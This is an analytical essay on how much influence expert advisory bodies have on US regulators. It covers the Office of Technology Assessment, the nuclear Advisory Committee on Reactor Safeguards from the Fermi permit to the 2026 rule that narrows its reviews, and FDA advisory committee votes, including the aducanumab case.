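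Evidence about Congress's decisions is patchier. The Scientist's article acknowledges that OTA reports only occasionally had a clear and identifiable impact. People who knew OTA well tend to rate its value highly, but many of them had worked there. Weingarten predicts in *OTA victim of politics, budget cuts* that the country will miss the office, but is open about having spent nearly ten years on its staff and still being fond of it. Bimber told The Washington Spectator that closing OTA helped clear the way for an anti-science mood in the Republican Party. That may be true, but the party's views on climate change and evolution had many other causes, and the effect of closing a small research office would be hard to separate from them.

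The evidence that OTA influenced regulators is weaker still. OTA published most of its reports, so agency officials could read them, but most of its work did not deal directly with licensing. OTA's annual report for 1977 lists saccharin among fourteen completed projects, and the others it names covered broad questions such as energy policy, the spread of nuclear materials and the computerisation of tax records. Any effect of such studies on an approval would have come years later, through a law or a budget, so the small number of visible effects does not show that OTA had little influence.

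### The work since 1995

Congress later gave much of OTA's job to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO began a small technology assessment pilot in 2002. In January 2019 it set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team with 49 staff, which has since grown to more than 100. Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) describes the team as working in OTA's shadow and predicts that its growth will depend on whether committees come to trust and rely on it.

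The new GAO team has some protection that OTA lacked. It belongs to a much larger agency whose audits Congress uses all the time, so a budget-cutter cannot remove it by abolishing one small agency. When an ordinary GAO audit makes a recommendation to an agency, that agency must tell Congress in writing what it has done about it. But the technology assessments, like OTA's, mostly offer policy options, which don't trigger this duty. In licensing decisions, the team's formal position is therefore much like OTA's.

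OTA still exists in law. A spending law of November 1995 provided for its termination, but Congress never repealed the act that authorised it, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment*. PolicyRisk's *Title 2, The Congress* shows that the founding section was still in the US Code in 2026. To revive the office, supporters therefore mainly need Congress to fund it. House Democrats tried to revive it in 2019, and there was still interest in April 2026, when the Center for Study of Responsive Law published Morgan's recollections of why OTA had closed.

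## The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards: required public review of nuclear licences

Congress gave the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) a fixed role in decisions, which OTA lacked. The committee, a panel of part-time outside experts, reviews applications to build and run nuclear reactors. The regulator must obtain the committee's report before it decides and must make the report public, but it does not have to follow the committee's advice. These rules date from 1957 and grew out of a dispute over a reactor near Detroit.

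### The Fermi permit

In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated American nuclear power. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) recounts that Congress created the AEC in 1946 with weapons as its first priority, and opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954. The AEC wanted those companies to succeed, and it also had to decide whether their reactors were safe enough to license. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had advised it since 1953, according to a compilation of the committee's reports by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over reactor licensing in 1975. But no law required the AEC to consult the committee or publish its reports.

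In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group led by the utility Detroit Edison, applied for a permit to build the Enrico Fermi reactor on the shore of Lake Erie, about 30 miles from Detroit. It was to be a fast breeder cooled by liquid sodium, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses. Engineers had little experience of such reactors, and in November 1955 the core of a small experimental breeder in Idaho had partly melted during a test. The committee had already written to the AEC about the project in July 1955 because of the plant's "novel character", as it recalled in its *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962).

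The committee advised the AEC on the permit in a letter of 6 June 1956. It knew of no proof that the reactor was unsafe, but it thought there was too little information to give assurance that the company could run the reactor at that site without danger to the public. It asked for a larger programme of experiments and could not say whether the results would arrive in time for the company's schedule.

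The AEC granted the construction permit anyway, on 4 August. It reasoned that the experiments could continue during construction, and that it could still refuse the separate operating licence if the results were bad. It also withheld the advisory committee's letter. After Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, told a congressional hearing that the advisers had doubts, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, asked to see the letter. The AEC offered a copy only if the Joint Committee kept it confidential, and the Joint Committee refused.

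The advice probably made little difference to the permit. The AEC made further proof of safety a condition of operating the plant, but its two-stage licensing would have required that proof anyway. The secrecy had a larger effect. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, was furious that the AEC had overruled its own safety experts and then kept their reasons from Congress.

### What Congress required in 1957

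In September 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited what companies would have to pay after a nuclear accident. Manufacturers and utilities wanted this protection badly, since a single accident could have bankrupted them. Anderson also used the act to change the committee's status.

The act made the committee a statutory body of up to 15 members. It had to review every application for a construction permit or operating licence for a power reactor, and for certain test reactors. The AEC had to put the committee's report in the public record of the application, except for any classified material. Congress also required public hearings on reactor applications. None of these requirements gave the committee a veto.

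The committee started work under the act within weeks. Its report *National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA)* (1957), dated 5 November, concerned a test reactor with a thermal power of up to 60 megawatts, three miles south of Sandusky, Ohio. The NRC's *ACRS 1957 Letter Reports* shows that the committee had written about four reactors by mid-November.

Under these rules the AEC could still have issued the Fermi permit in 1956. But the company's opponents could have read the committee's letter at once and quoted it at a hearing, and the commissioners would have had to defend their decision against it. That might have led the commissioners to wait for the experiments, though it might also have led the committee to write a milder letter.

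### The court case and the accident

Three trade unions, led by the United Auto Workers, challenged the permit. They argued that the AEC had to be satisfied that the reactor was safe before allowing construction, and a federal appeals court agreed in 1960. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the ruling in June 1961 by seven votes to two. It held that the AEC needed a definitive finding of safety only when it granted an operating licence, and that it did not need "compelling reasons" to allow construction near a large city. The Court also refused to assume that the AEC would exceed its powers when the company later asked to operate the plant.

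Justice Douglas, in dissent, thought this unrealistic. Once a company has invested millions, he wrote, the momentum is on its side, and no agency wants to be the architect of a "white elephant". His point resembles Aghion and Tirole's about the thesis jury. The majority ruled only on when the AEC had to find the reactor safe, not on whether the committee had been right about the evidence.

The committee kept reviewing the reactor as the company built it. It discussed the finished design in June 1962 and, in October, an application to run the reactor at up to 1 megawatt of heat, a tiny fraction of its intended power. It later approved operation, as it noted in its *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969). Then, on 5 October 1966, a metal plate came loose at the bottom of the reactor vessel and blocked the flow of sodium, causing some of the fuel to melt. Nobody was hurt. The reactor ran again from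 1970 and closed permanently in 1972.

The accident showed that melting fuel was a realistic hazard at this plant, but not that the committee had been right in 1956. Its judgment then, that the evidence was too thin to give assurance, could have been correct even if the reactor had run for decades without trouble. By 1966 the committee had seen ten more years of evidence and had given its approval. The cause was also mundane, since the plate belonged to a liner that the designers had added as a precaution in case fuel melted. The melted fuel did not collect into a mass and set off a small nuclear explosion, which had been one of the worst fears about breeders. The AEC's defenders could claim that as support, but a single accident that ended well is weak evidence of how the next one would have ended.

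### From application to decision

The procedure has kept roughly the same order since 1957. A company applies for a permit or licence and submits an analysis of how the plant would behave in normal use and in accidents. The regulator's staff check the analysis, question the company and write a safety evaluation. The committee then examines the application and the staff's work. A subcommittee usually meets first, and the full committee follows, with the company and the staff there to answer questions. The committee sends the Commission's chairman a letter, which becomes public. After any hearing, the Commission or officials acting for it decide whether to grant the permit or licence.

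In the review of the Fermi plant's restart, for example, the committee's part took about four weeks. A list of records by the NRC official Felton includes a report to the committee dated 21 November 1969. A subcommittee met at the plant four days later. The full committee met from 11 to 13 December and sent its letter on 18 December.

The committee is separate from the NRC's staff and reports directly to the Commission, which appoints its members. The NRC (2024) lists the experience it looks for in members, including reactor operations, accident analysis, materials science and several kinds of engineering. In a favourable letter, the committee normally states that there is reasonable assurance that the company can build or run the plant without undue risk to the public. It may also name problems that the company should solve first, and a member who disagrees can add separate comments.

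The committee has seldom recommended outright against a licence. Its members usually press a concern in meetings until the company changes the design, the staff produce a better answer or the members drop the point. Comparing the committee's letters with licensing decisions would therefore show almost perfect agreement, whether the committee had changed a design or merely endorsed the staff's conclusions.

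### Core meltdown and emergency cooling

The committee's advice had a larger effect in 1966, when the committee threatened to write a letter the AEC did not want the public to read.

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the fragments of split atoms are radioactive. This heat is about 7 per cent of full power at first and still more than 1 per cent an hour later. If a large pipe broke and the cooling water escaped, an emergency system would have to pump in replacement water quickly to keep the fuel from melting. Engineers expected the containment, a strong shell around the reactor, to hold in the radioactive material even if the emergency cooling failed.

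That expectation came from small reactors. By the mid-1960s utilities were ordering much larger ones, including Indian Point 2, north of New York City, and Dresden 3, southwest of Chicago. Each would produce more than 2,500 megawatts of heat, and 7 per cent of that is 175 megawatts, nearly three times the full power of the test reactor near Sandusky. A melted core of this size might burn through the steel vessel and then the containment floor, an accident engineers nicknamed the "China syndrome". The containment therefore depended on the emergency cooling and was no longer a separate line of defence.

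The committee was already interested in this equipment. NRC's *ACRS 1964 Letter Reports* lists a general report on "engineered safeguards", the systems that limit an accident, from November 1964. In 1966, while reviewing Indian Point 2 and Dresden 3, committee members pressed the manufacturers on what would happen if emergency cooling failed. They then prepared to send the AEC a general letter on core melting, asking for better protection in future plants.

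The AEC could legally have ignored such a letter, but anyone opposing a reactor could have used it at a hearing, where an AEC witness would have had to explain why the government's own experts no longer trusted the containment. To avoid this, senior AEC officials offered to set up a special task force on core melting and emergency cooling. The committee held back its general letter and reported favourably on the two plants, whose manufacturers had meanwhile strengthened their emergency cooling.

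In 1967 the task force, led by William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, judged a meltdown unlikely but accepted that one could breach the containment. It recommended making emergency cooling more reliable and put less weight on designing plants to cope with a melted core, an approach some committee members had wanted. The AEC made emergency cooling a central part of its reviews. After small-scale tests in Idaho raised new doubts about whether emergency cooling water would reach the core, the AEC issued interim standards in 1971. It adopted final rules in 1973, after more than a hundred days of hearings.

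This is better evidence of influence than the Fermi permit. The AEC knew what the committee was about to write, plainly disliked it and offered something in exchange for silence. It might have studied core melting eventually anyway, since its own laboratories understood the physics. But it had shown no hurry, and the task force followed the draft letter within months. The committee deserves less of the credit for the later standards, because the failed tests and outside critics also added to the pressure for them.

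But the bargain also meant that people living near the new plants learned less about the danger in 1966 than the letter would have told them. Some of the committee's power came from its ability to publish, and it used that power by agreeing not to publish the letter. In 1979 about half the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The molten fuel stayed inside the steel vessel and the containment held, so the accident confirmed that large cores could melt but did not test what would happen if molten fuel escaped the vessel.

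### Delay, duplication and endless questions

The committee's critics say it repeats work the regulator has already done. Gayed (2026), in *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, calls it in effect a second regulator. He argues that its reviews add months to licensing, and that companies pay for the extra staff briefings and document requests through hourly fees. Gayed writes for investors in nuclear companies, who benefit from faster licences, but people who value the committee make similar complaints.

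Jeffrey Merrifield, a former NRC commissioner, told a House hearing that the committee had been very valuable when the Commission was struggling with a technical issue and wanted a second opinion. But he also concluded, having taken part in a study that interviewed more than 35 former commissioners and senior staff, that the committee could work more efficiently without losing its independence. At the same hearing, Maria Korsnick, who heads the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute, praised the competence of the NRC's staff but said the committee was needed, according to the House Energy Subcommittee's *Energy Subcommittee Holds Hearing on Nuclear Energy Licensing Reform*.

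A second review is useful only if it can reach a different answer, and the committee has sometimes disagreed with the regulator's staff. In October 1964 the committee reported favourably on a reactor planned for Bodega Bay in California, close to the San Andreas fault. Days later the AEC's staff concluded that the earthquake risk made the site unsuitable, and the utility abandoned the project. The case does not prove that the committee makes reactors safer, because here the staff were more cautious. But it shows that competent people can disagree about the same application, and a Commission should want to know when they do.

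Critics are more confident that the committee causes delay than the evidence warrants. According to Gayed, the NRC estimates that dropping the committee from a licence renewal, in which an existing plant asks to keep running, saves 87.5 hours of review, or about two weeks' work for one person. Hours of work can understate the wait, because an application that just misses one meeting may sit until the next, and a company with thousands of workers on site loses money every day it waits.

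The complaint about unlimited questions is harder to answer. A member can always ask for one more analysis and has little reason to stop, since the committee does not pay for the work. A company cannot plan around a review with no clear end. But the emergency cooling dispute began with such a question, about the failure of a system that was supposed not to fail. A fixed list of permitted topics would make reviews more predictable but would tend to exclude risks that nobody had thought of when writing it. Korsnick said she believed the committee could concentrate on new issues while keeping its "curiosity", though how well that works depends on who decides which issues are new.

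### Executive Order 14300

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, on reform of the NRC, on 23 May 2025. The order directed the agency to cut the committee's personnel and functions to the minimum needed for its statutory duties, and to focus the committee's licensing reviews on "truly novel or noteworthy" issues (White House, 2025). It also set tight deadlines for licensing decisions, including 18 months for a new reactor. A president cannot repeal the 1957 act by order, so the committee kept its place in new reactor licensing. But the committee also had duties that came only from regulation, and the NRC could remove those.

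The committee began to narrow its reviews before the NRC changed its rules. PolicyRisk's *ACRS Gears Up for Slimmed-Down Nuclear Plant Safety Review* (2025) describes a notice that announced the narrower focus and a meeting on the construction permit for a plant at Kemmerer, Wyoming.

The NRC published the rule itself on 17 November 2026. As The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports, it makes these changes:

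| Subject | Before | Under the 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Licence renewals | The Commission had to refer them to the committee | The Commission may ask for a review |
| The NRC's safety research | The committee reviewed it every three years | No regular review |
| Proposals for new rules | The committee could recommend one and get a response within 90 days | No such right |
| Emergency plans beyond the site, and physical security | No express exclusion | Outside the committee's reviews |
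| Size | At most 15 members, with no minimum | At least seven members and at most 15 |

The rule was due to take effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC received significant adverse comments by 17 December 2026. The NRC used a fast procedure meant for uncontroversial changes.

The licence renewals drew Gayed's attention because 85 are coming up. At 87.5 hours each, they account for about 7,400 hours of saved work, while he puts the saving from the research reviews at 73,100 hours, so most of the reduction is unrelated to any company's licence. The Vanguard USA reports that the NRC estimates the saving at $16.1 million in total, or about $390,000 a year when discounted at 7 per cent, which is modest for an agency that spends nearly $1 billion a year.

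Ending the Commission's duty to respond within 90 days to the committee's proposals for new rules probably reduces the committee's influence more than the loss of routine renewal reviews. That duty let the committee raise a problem common to many plants without waiting for a relevant application. The committee can still write about such a problem when it reviews a new reactor or a proposed safety standard.

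The NRC presented the change as a better use of scarce expertise. In the announcement reproduced in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, said that the rule reflected its mission. His support carries some weight because he knows how the committee spends its time. But the Commission appoints the members, so he would have had good reason to be polite about its rule even if he had doubts. The new minimum of seven members also allows cuts, since the committee had nine over the previous year. Seven people would have to cover eight fields of experience that the NRC listed in 2024.

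Criticism of the order has mostly concerned the NRC as a whole. In E&E News' *Trump forces showdown over nuclear regulation*, former NRC chair Stephen Burns said he worried about an intrusion on the agency's historic independence. Guerra and Khlaaf warn that pressure to power AI data centres may push regulators to license novel designs too fast. If they are right, independent review of novel designs becomes more useful, which is the work the order leaves to the committee.

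The committee also keeps its statutory role in reviewing proposed safety standards. That role could matter a good deal while the NRC rewrites its regulations, as the same order requires. One NRC proposal would let companies study site hazards in less depth for reactors that could do less harm. The NRC would judge the potential harm partly by the radiation dose people might receive if nothing limited a release.

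Congress may also narrow the statute. The House passed the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act in November 2026, as Keith (2026) reports in *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures*, and the bill then went to the Senate. According to the House Energy Subcommittee's *Energy Subcommittee Advances Six Bills to Support Safe and Reliable Nuclear Power*, the bill would direct the committee to novel issues that are significant for safety, directly related to reactor design and not ones it has acted on before. This is stricter than the executive order, under which an issue can be noteworthy without being novel.

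The difference would have mattered in 1966. Indian Point 2 and Dresden 3 were larger versions of a familiar type of reactor, and the committee had been approving plants with containments for years. Its members could have argued that the larger size made core melting a new issue. The AEC, which did not want the letter, could have replied that the committee had already dealt with containment.

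## FDA advisory committees: votes the agency may ignore

Before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides on a new drug, it can ask a committee of outside experts for advice. The nuclear regulator must obtain its committee's report on every new reactor, but the FDA largely chooses which drugs its committees review. Most of the FDA's committees vote in public, so researchers can compare hundreds of votes with the agency's subsequent decisions. The two usually match, but this does not necessarily mean that the votes influenced the decisions.

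### How a drug reaches a committee

A company that wants to sell a new drug applies to the FDA with the results of its trials. Agency staff do a first review and pick out questions for outside advisers, according to McKinsey's *FDA advisory committee outcomes*. They might ask, for example, whether a small benefit justifies a dangerous side effect. The questions go to one of the agency's standing committees, each of which covers a field such as cancer or psychiatric drugs.

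Since 2007, the law has required the FDA to refer a drug to an advisory committee before approving it if the agency has never approved the active ingredient, unless it summarises its reasons for not doing so in the letter that tells the company its decision (statute published by GovInfo). After a committee makes its recommendations, the agency has 90 days to tell the company its decision, or why it has not reached one, and must record its rationale. It has no comparable duty to respond publicly to a committee whose advice it rejects. Craven (2022) reports in *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* that the FDA does not typically elaborate on its disagreement when it approves a drug that a committee voted against.

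The FDA also appoints the members. Permanent members serve for several years, while temporary members join for a particular meeting because they know the disease or the type of trial. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that about half of the voting members at 88 meetings were temporary. Most voters are physicians or scientists, but some represent patients or consumers. An industry representative takes part but does not vote.

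Before the meeting, the company and the agency's staff normally each write a briefing document. The company argues for its drug. The staff summarise the trials, the side effects and their doubts, and set out the questions for the committee. The public typically sees both documents about two days before the meeting.

At the meeting, both sides give presentations and answer members' questions, and patients and other members of the public can speak. The members then discuss the questions and vote. Committees used to vote aloud, one member after another, and McKinsey's consultants suspected that influential members swayed the rest. The FDA moved to simultaneous voting in the late 2000s, so members now vote before hearing how others voted. Each member then explains their vote for the record.

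### What the agency controls

An FDA advisory committee can consider only the questions the agency brings to it. Pink Sheet's *The Pazdur Effect* recounts that in December 2019 the FDA put luspatercept, a drug for anaemia, on the cancer committee's agenda and removed it less than a week later. The agency approved the drug for that use the following April without the committee's advice. The staff may have resolved their doubts in the meantime, in which case a meeting would have wasted time. But the committee could not have insisted on reviewing the drug even if its members had doubts of their own, whereas the reactor committee could raise core melting in 1966 without waiting for the regulator to ask.

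The wording of the question matters too. In April 2026 the FDA asked its cancer committee whether camizestrant, AstraZeneca's breast cancer drug, had shown a clinically meaningful benefit when doctors switched patients to it after detecting a mutation but before their tumours had visibly grown. The committee voted 6 to 3 against. In McKenzie's *FDA's end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'*, a former FDA cancer regulator who attended said the members had become fixated on whether patients lived longer, which the trial was too small to show. She was not neutral, since she would have voted yes, but she thought a broader discussion of the switching strategy would have been more useful.

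Three months later, another committee considered deramiocel, a cell therapy for heart disease in boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Its maker, Capricor, said the trial had succeeded. The FDA wrote in its briefing document that the trial had missed its main goals, and the company accused the agency of relying on a draft analysis plan that was never meant for the application. The committee had to decide whether there was "substantial evidence of effectiveness", the legal standard for approval, and voted 9 to 3 that there was not. One member who voted no was frustrated by the phrasing and said she was answering "the question that was asked", according to BioSpace's *FDA reviewers vote against approval of Capricor's DMD therapy*. A vote on whether doctors should be able to offer the therapy to patients with no alternative might have been closer.

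The FDA also decides whether a committee reviews a drug a second time. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, identified eight new drugs that went back to a committee between 2010 and 2021. In six cases the vote changed from no to yes, and the FDA approved all eight drugs after the second meeting. But when the agency approved a drug after a negative vote, it usually did so without going back to the committee, even when there were new data.

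FDA staff have good reasons to set the agenda. They have read the whole application, which can run to many thousands of pages, and they know where the evidence is weakest. An expert who spends a few days on a drug might concentrate on the wrong problem. But setting the agenda also lets an agency with a preferred answer ask the question most likely to produce it, and outsiders will have trouble telling whether it has done so.

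### How often the agency follows the vote

Audrey Zhang and colleagues, in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019), compared votes at 376 committee meetings on drugs and medical devices from 2008 to 2015 with the FDA's later actions. The agency departed from the advice in 22 per cent of cases. Daval and colleagues examined 409 meetings on human drugs from 2010 to 2021, including some without a vote, and checked the FDA's actions one year after the vote and again at the end of November 2022.

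| Study and type of decision | When the researchers checked | Agreement after a favourable vote | Agreement after an unfavourable vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, all types | Within one year | 77% | 81% |
| Daval and colleagues, new drugs | After one year | 85% (127 of 149) | 88% (58 of 66) |
| Daval and colleagues, new drugs | November 2022 | 97% (142 of 147) | 67% (40 of 60) |

The figures for Zhang and colleagues are derived from the rates reported in MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019). The FDA departed from 23 per cent of favourable recommendations and 19 per cent of unfavourable ones. Because most of the advice was favourable, three-quarters of the departures made the FDA stricter than its committee. Daval and colleagues report the reverse for new drugs. By 2022, the agency had approved 20 drugs after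 a negative vote, whereas only five with a positive vote had never been approved.

The two studies disagree mainly because approval takes time. An application still waiting after a year counts as a refusal, even if the company only has to answer questions about its factory. In Zhang and colleagues' sample, the FDA held back 48 new products despite favourable votes, and *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan 2019) reports that 29 of them later won approval. Counting those 29 as agreement would by itself cut the rate of disagreement from 22 to 14 per cent, but some of the drugs with negative votes must also have won approval later, which would raise the rate again.

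A longer follow-up may count approvals based on evidence the committee never saw as disagreements with its vote. In the data of Daval and colleagues, drugs approved after a positive vote typically won approval 74 days later, but those approved after a negative vote took a median of 700 days, long enough for a company to finish another trial. The committee's members might also have voted for the drug if they had seen the new evidence. The 67 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of how often the agency follows a negative vote, and the one-year figure of 88 per cent is probably closer.

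Timing may also explain why two studies found such different rates of disagreement on safety votes. In these votes, committees vote on whether a drug already on sale should carry a new warning, be restricted or be withdrawn. Brennan reports that the FDA departed from 13 of 27 such votes in the earlier study. In 12 of those cases, it had not taken the recommended action within a year. Daval and colleagues, who allowed more time, counted only three departures in 26 votes. Even when the FDA eventually agrees, patients may be exposed to the risk in the meantime.

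Other counts are similar. Chaudhry and colleagues put agreement at 85.2 per cent. *Innovation Adoption by Committee* (Canen and Iaryczower, 2024) cites a government database in which the FDA fully follows 84 per cent of its committees' recommendations and partly follows another 10 per cent. The "partly" category is useful because a comparison of yes and no votes misses cases where the agency approves a drug against advice but for fewer patients, or follows the advice but omits a warning that the members wanted.

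### Why agreement is not influence

In Daval and colleagues' data on new drugs, committees voted for 149 drugs and against 66, excluding ties. Within a year the FDA had approved 127 of the drugs with favourable votes and eight of those with unfavourable votes, so its action matched the vote in 185 of 215 cases, or 86 per cent.

The same votes, decisions and agreement rate are consistent with very different levels of committee influence. If the staff had made up their minds about every drug before the meeting and nothing the members said could change them, the committees had no influence on these decisions. If the FDA would have approved all 215 drugs within a year without advice, the unfavourable votes led it to hold back 58 of them, so the advice changed 27 per cent of the decisions. If it would have refused them all without advice, the 127 approvals that followed favourable votes were due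 to the advice, and the share rises to 59 per cent.

Competent people reading the same trials should often agree, even if neither group influences the other. If each drug has a right answer, and the staff and the committee each find it independently 92 per cent of the time, both will be right in about 84.6 per cent of cases and both wrong in about 0.6 per cent, so they will agree on about 85 per cent of drugs. This is almost exactly the rate Daval and colleagues found. In reality their errors are not independent, since a flaw in a trial can mislead everyone, and that makes agreement without influence even more likely.

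FDA staff sometimes have evidence that the committee does not. In 2019 the cancer committee voted 8 to 5 to delay a decision on selinexor, a drug for multiple myeloma, until a larger trial had finished. The FDA approved it anyway, using confidential early data from that trial as well as the study the committee had discussed, according to MedCity News. The larger trial later succeeded, and the agency widened the approval in 2020. The committee could still have been right to want to wait without the confidential data.

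The agency can also influence the committee. Members read a briefing document by FDA staff before they vote, and for the deramiocel meeting the staff wrote that the trial had failed. If such documents persuade members, the agreement rate partly measures the FDA's influence on its advisers. Daval and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. They suggest that agreement may arise because the advice convinces the agency, because members predict what the agency was already going to do, or because the agency organises the committee to favour the decision it wants.

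The drugs that committees see are also not a random sample. Craven reports that committees reviewed only 114 of the 482 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2010 to 2021. If FDA staff refer hard cases, where they are less sure of their own view, advice is more likely to change the outcome, so the same rate of agreement would suggest more influence than it would in easy cases. But the agency might also refer a drug to win support for an unpopular decision it has already made. Nobody can tell which way the selection distorts the figures without knowing which motive is more common.

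Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA was more likely to depart from advice when the committee was divided. This doesn't show whether clear advice influences the agency, because a drug with excellent results would get a unanimous vote and an approval even if neither body considered the other's view.

### A comparison that would isolate the effect

To measure a committee's influence, researchers would need to know what the FDA would have done without it. The staff could write down a provisional decision before the meeting, seal it and compare it with the final one. This would take little effort, but officials might become reluctant to change their minds if they knew someone would later count the changes. The agency's internal reviews may already contain something close to a sealed decision. MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration*,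 examined how often officials disagreed with one another about new drugs from 2011 to 2015.

A stronger test would send a random half of the applications that staff considered borderline to a committee. If the FDA approved 60 per cent of those and 75 per cent of the rest, the meetings would have lowered the approval rate by 15 percentage points. The experiment would also capture any effect of staff reviewing a drug more carefully because they expect to defend their work in public, which sealed decisions would miss. But changes in opposite directions could cancel out in the average, so the best design would use both methods. It would take years, because by 2021 committees were voting on only eight new drugs a year.

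Existing data allow a rougher comparison. A drug that wins 7 to 6 probably has much the same evidence behind it as one that loses 6 to 7. If the FDA approved far more of the narrow winners, the vote itself was probably responsible. This comparison would measure the effect of the result but not of the discussion, and it would cover only split votes, where the FDA was most willing to ignore the committee.

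Canen and Iaryczower look instead at the quality of the advice. They use transcripts from 2007 to 2020 to model a committee whose members start out unsure whether a product works and update their beliefs as they hear answers to their questions. Members differ in how much they mind approving a bad product or rejecting a good one, and they keep asking until enough of them want to stop. According to the model's estimates, seven of 15 committees gave the correct recommendation more than 80 per cent of the time, but four did so less than half the time. The difference between those four and the rest came almost entirely from members' preferences rather than the quality of their information. Cutting the discussion short generally made the recommendations worse.

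These results are some evidence that meetings give members more than they could get from reading the documents at home. The results depend on the model, because nobody can directly observe which recommendations were correct. They also do not show that the FDA makes better decisions after hearing the advice, since its staff may already know everything the members learn by asking questions.

### Aducanumab

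The FDA's best-known rejection of a committee's advice concerned aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. The drug clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials because an interim analysis predicted that both would fail. A later analysis of more data showed that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22 per cent more slowly than those on placebo, but the other trial still showed no benefit. Many patients on the high dose had swelling or small bleeds in the brain, though most had no symptoms.

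The committee met on 6 November 2020. The FDA's neurology staff thought the successful trial persuasive, but one of the agency's statisticians disagreed, and the briefing material contained both views. The committee was asked whether the successful trial by itself provided strong evidence that the drug worked. One member voted yes, eight voted no and two were uncertain. The committee was also asked whether it was reasonable, given everything else, to treat that trial as the main evidence of effectiveness. Ten members voted no and one was uncertain. The vote is hard to explain as deference to the agency, because the officials running the review had argued for the drug.

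On 7 June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab on different grounds. It used accelerated approval, which allows a drug for a serious disease onto the market based on an effect that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients, in this case the removal of amyloid. The committee had not voted on whether removing amyloid was likely to predict a benefit, and an FDA official had said at the meeting that the agency was not using amyloid in this way. Biogen had to run another trial and report the results by 2030.

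Three committee members resigned within days. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues, which may be relevant when weighing the study's criticism of the FDA, though its counts come from public records. In July the agency's acting commissioner, Janet Woodcock, asked the health department's inspector general to investigate contacts between her staff and Biogen. Two House committees reported in December 2022 that the contacts had been unusually close, with more than a hundred meetings, calls and email exchanges in a year, and that the agency and the company had worked together on the briefing document. In January 2025 the inspector general raised concerns about three of the 24 accelerated approvals it had examined, including that of aducanumab.

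An agreement study counts this case as a plain departure from the committee's advice, but the advice probably had some influence on the kind of approval. Before the meeting, the neurology staff had argued that the evidence could support an ordinary approval. Afterwards, the agency chose a route that made the company prove the benefit later. This choice cannot be attributed to the committee alone, because the FDA's own statisticians had also objected. The FDA published an unusually full rebuttal of the committee's concerns. Craven says that Daval and his co-authors saw this rebuttal as a model for how the agency should answer its advisers.

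The vote also mattered outside the FDA. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, decided to pay for the drug only for patients in clinical trials, and several large hospitals declined to offer it. Joseph Ross, who worked on Zhang and colleagues' study, had told MedCity News in 2019 that if evidence was not strong enough for a committee, "you have to wonder if it's strong enough for the payers". The vote made Medicare's decision much easier to defend, though Medicare could have reached the same view from the trials alone.

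Aducanumab sold very little. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the follow-up trial before it finished, though the trial might have shown whether the committee or the agency was right. The company said it wanted to put the money into other Alzheimer's work, and that safety and effectiveness were not the reason.

### Fewer meetings

The FDA was already consulting its committees less before aducanumab. Daval and colleagues counted 50 meetings on human drugs in 2012 and 18 in 2021. According to Craven, the share of newly approved drugs that had gone to a committee fell from 59 per cent in 2011 to 6 per cent in 2021. Possible reasons include the cost of preparing for a meeting, more reliance on internal reviews and the pandemic, though the agency had little trouble moving meetings online. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical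 trial evidence*, a 2026 literature review, suggests that the decline is strategic and that the FDA avoids going back to its advisers before a controversial reversal. That is possible, but a heavy workload alone would produce similar figures.

The decline became a matter of policy after new leaders arrived in 2025. That September George Tidmarsh, who ran the FDA's drug centre, said the agency "would like to get away" from meetings on individual drugs, which he called redundant and a lot of work for the company and the agency. KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* reports that he would still have consulted committees on general issues, such as how to regulate a class of drugs. In his view, the other meetings were useful mainly for letting the public see how the FDA worked, and the agency had just begun publishing the letters in which it declines applications.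 Tidmarsh then disputed the report, and BioSpace's *FDA Flip-Flops on Scrapping Adcomms* quotes a statement that the agency would decide "on a case-by-case basis" whether to convene a committee. He resigned in November over an unrelated matter.

The FDA held no advisory committee meetings on a drug for nine months after a session in July 2025. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies counted seven meetings that year. The agency went against the vote in three of the seven cases (about 43 per cent), compared with 16 per cent from 2020 to 2024. Seven cases are too few to show that the FDA had become more willing to overrule its advisers.

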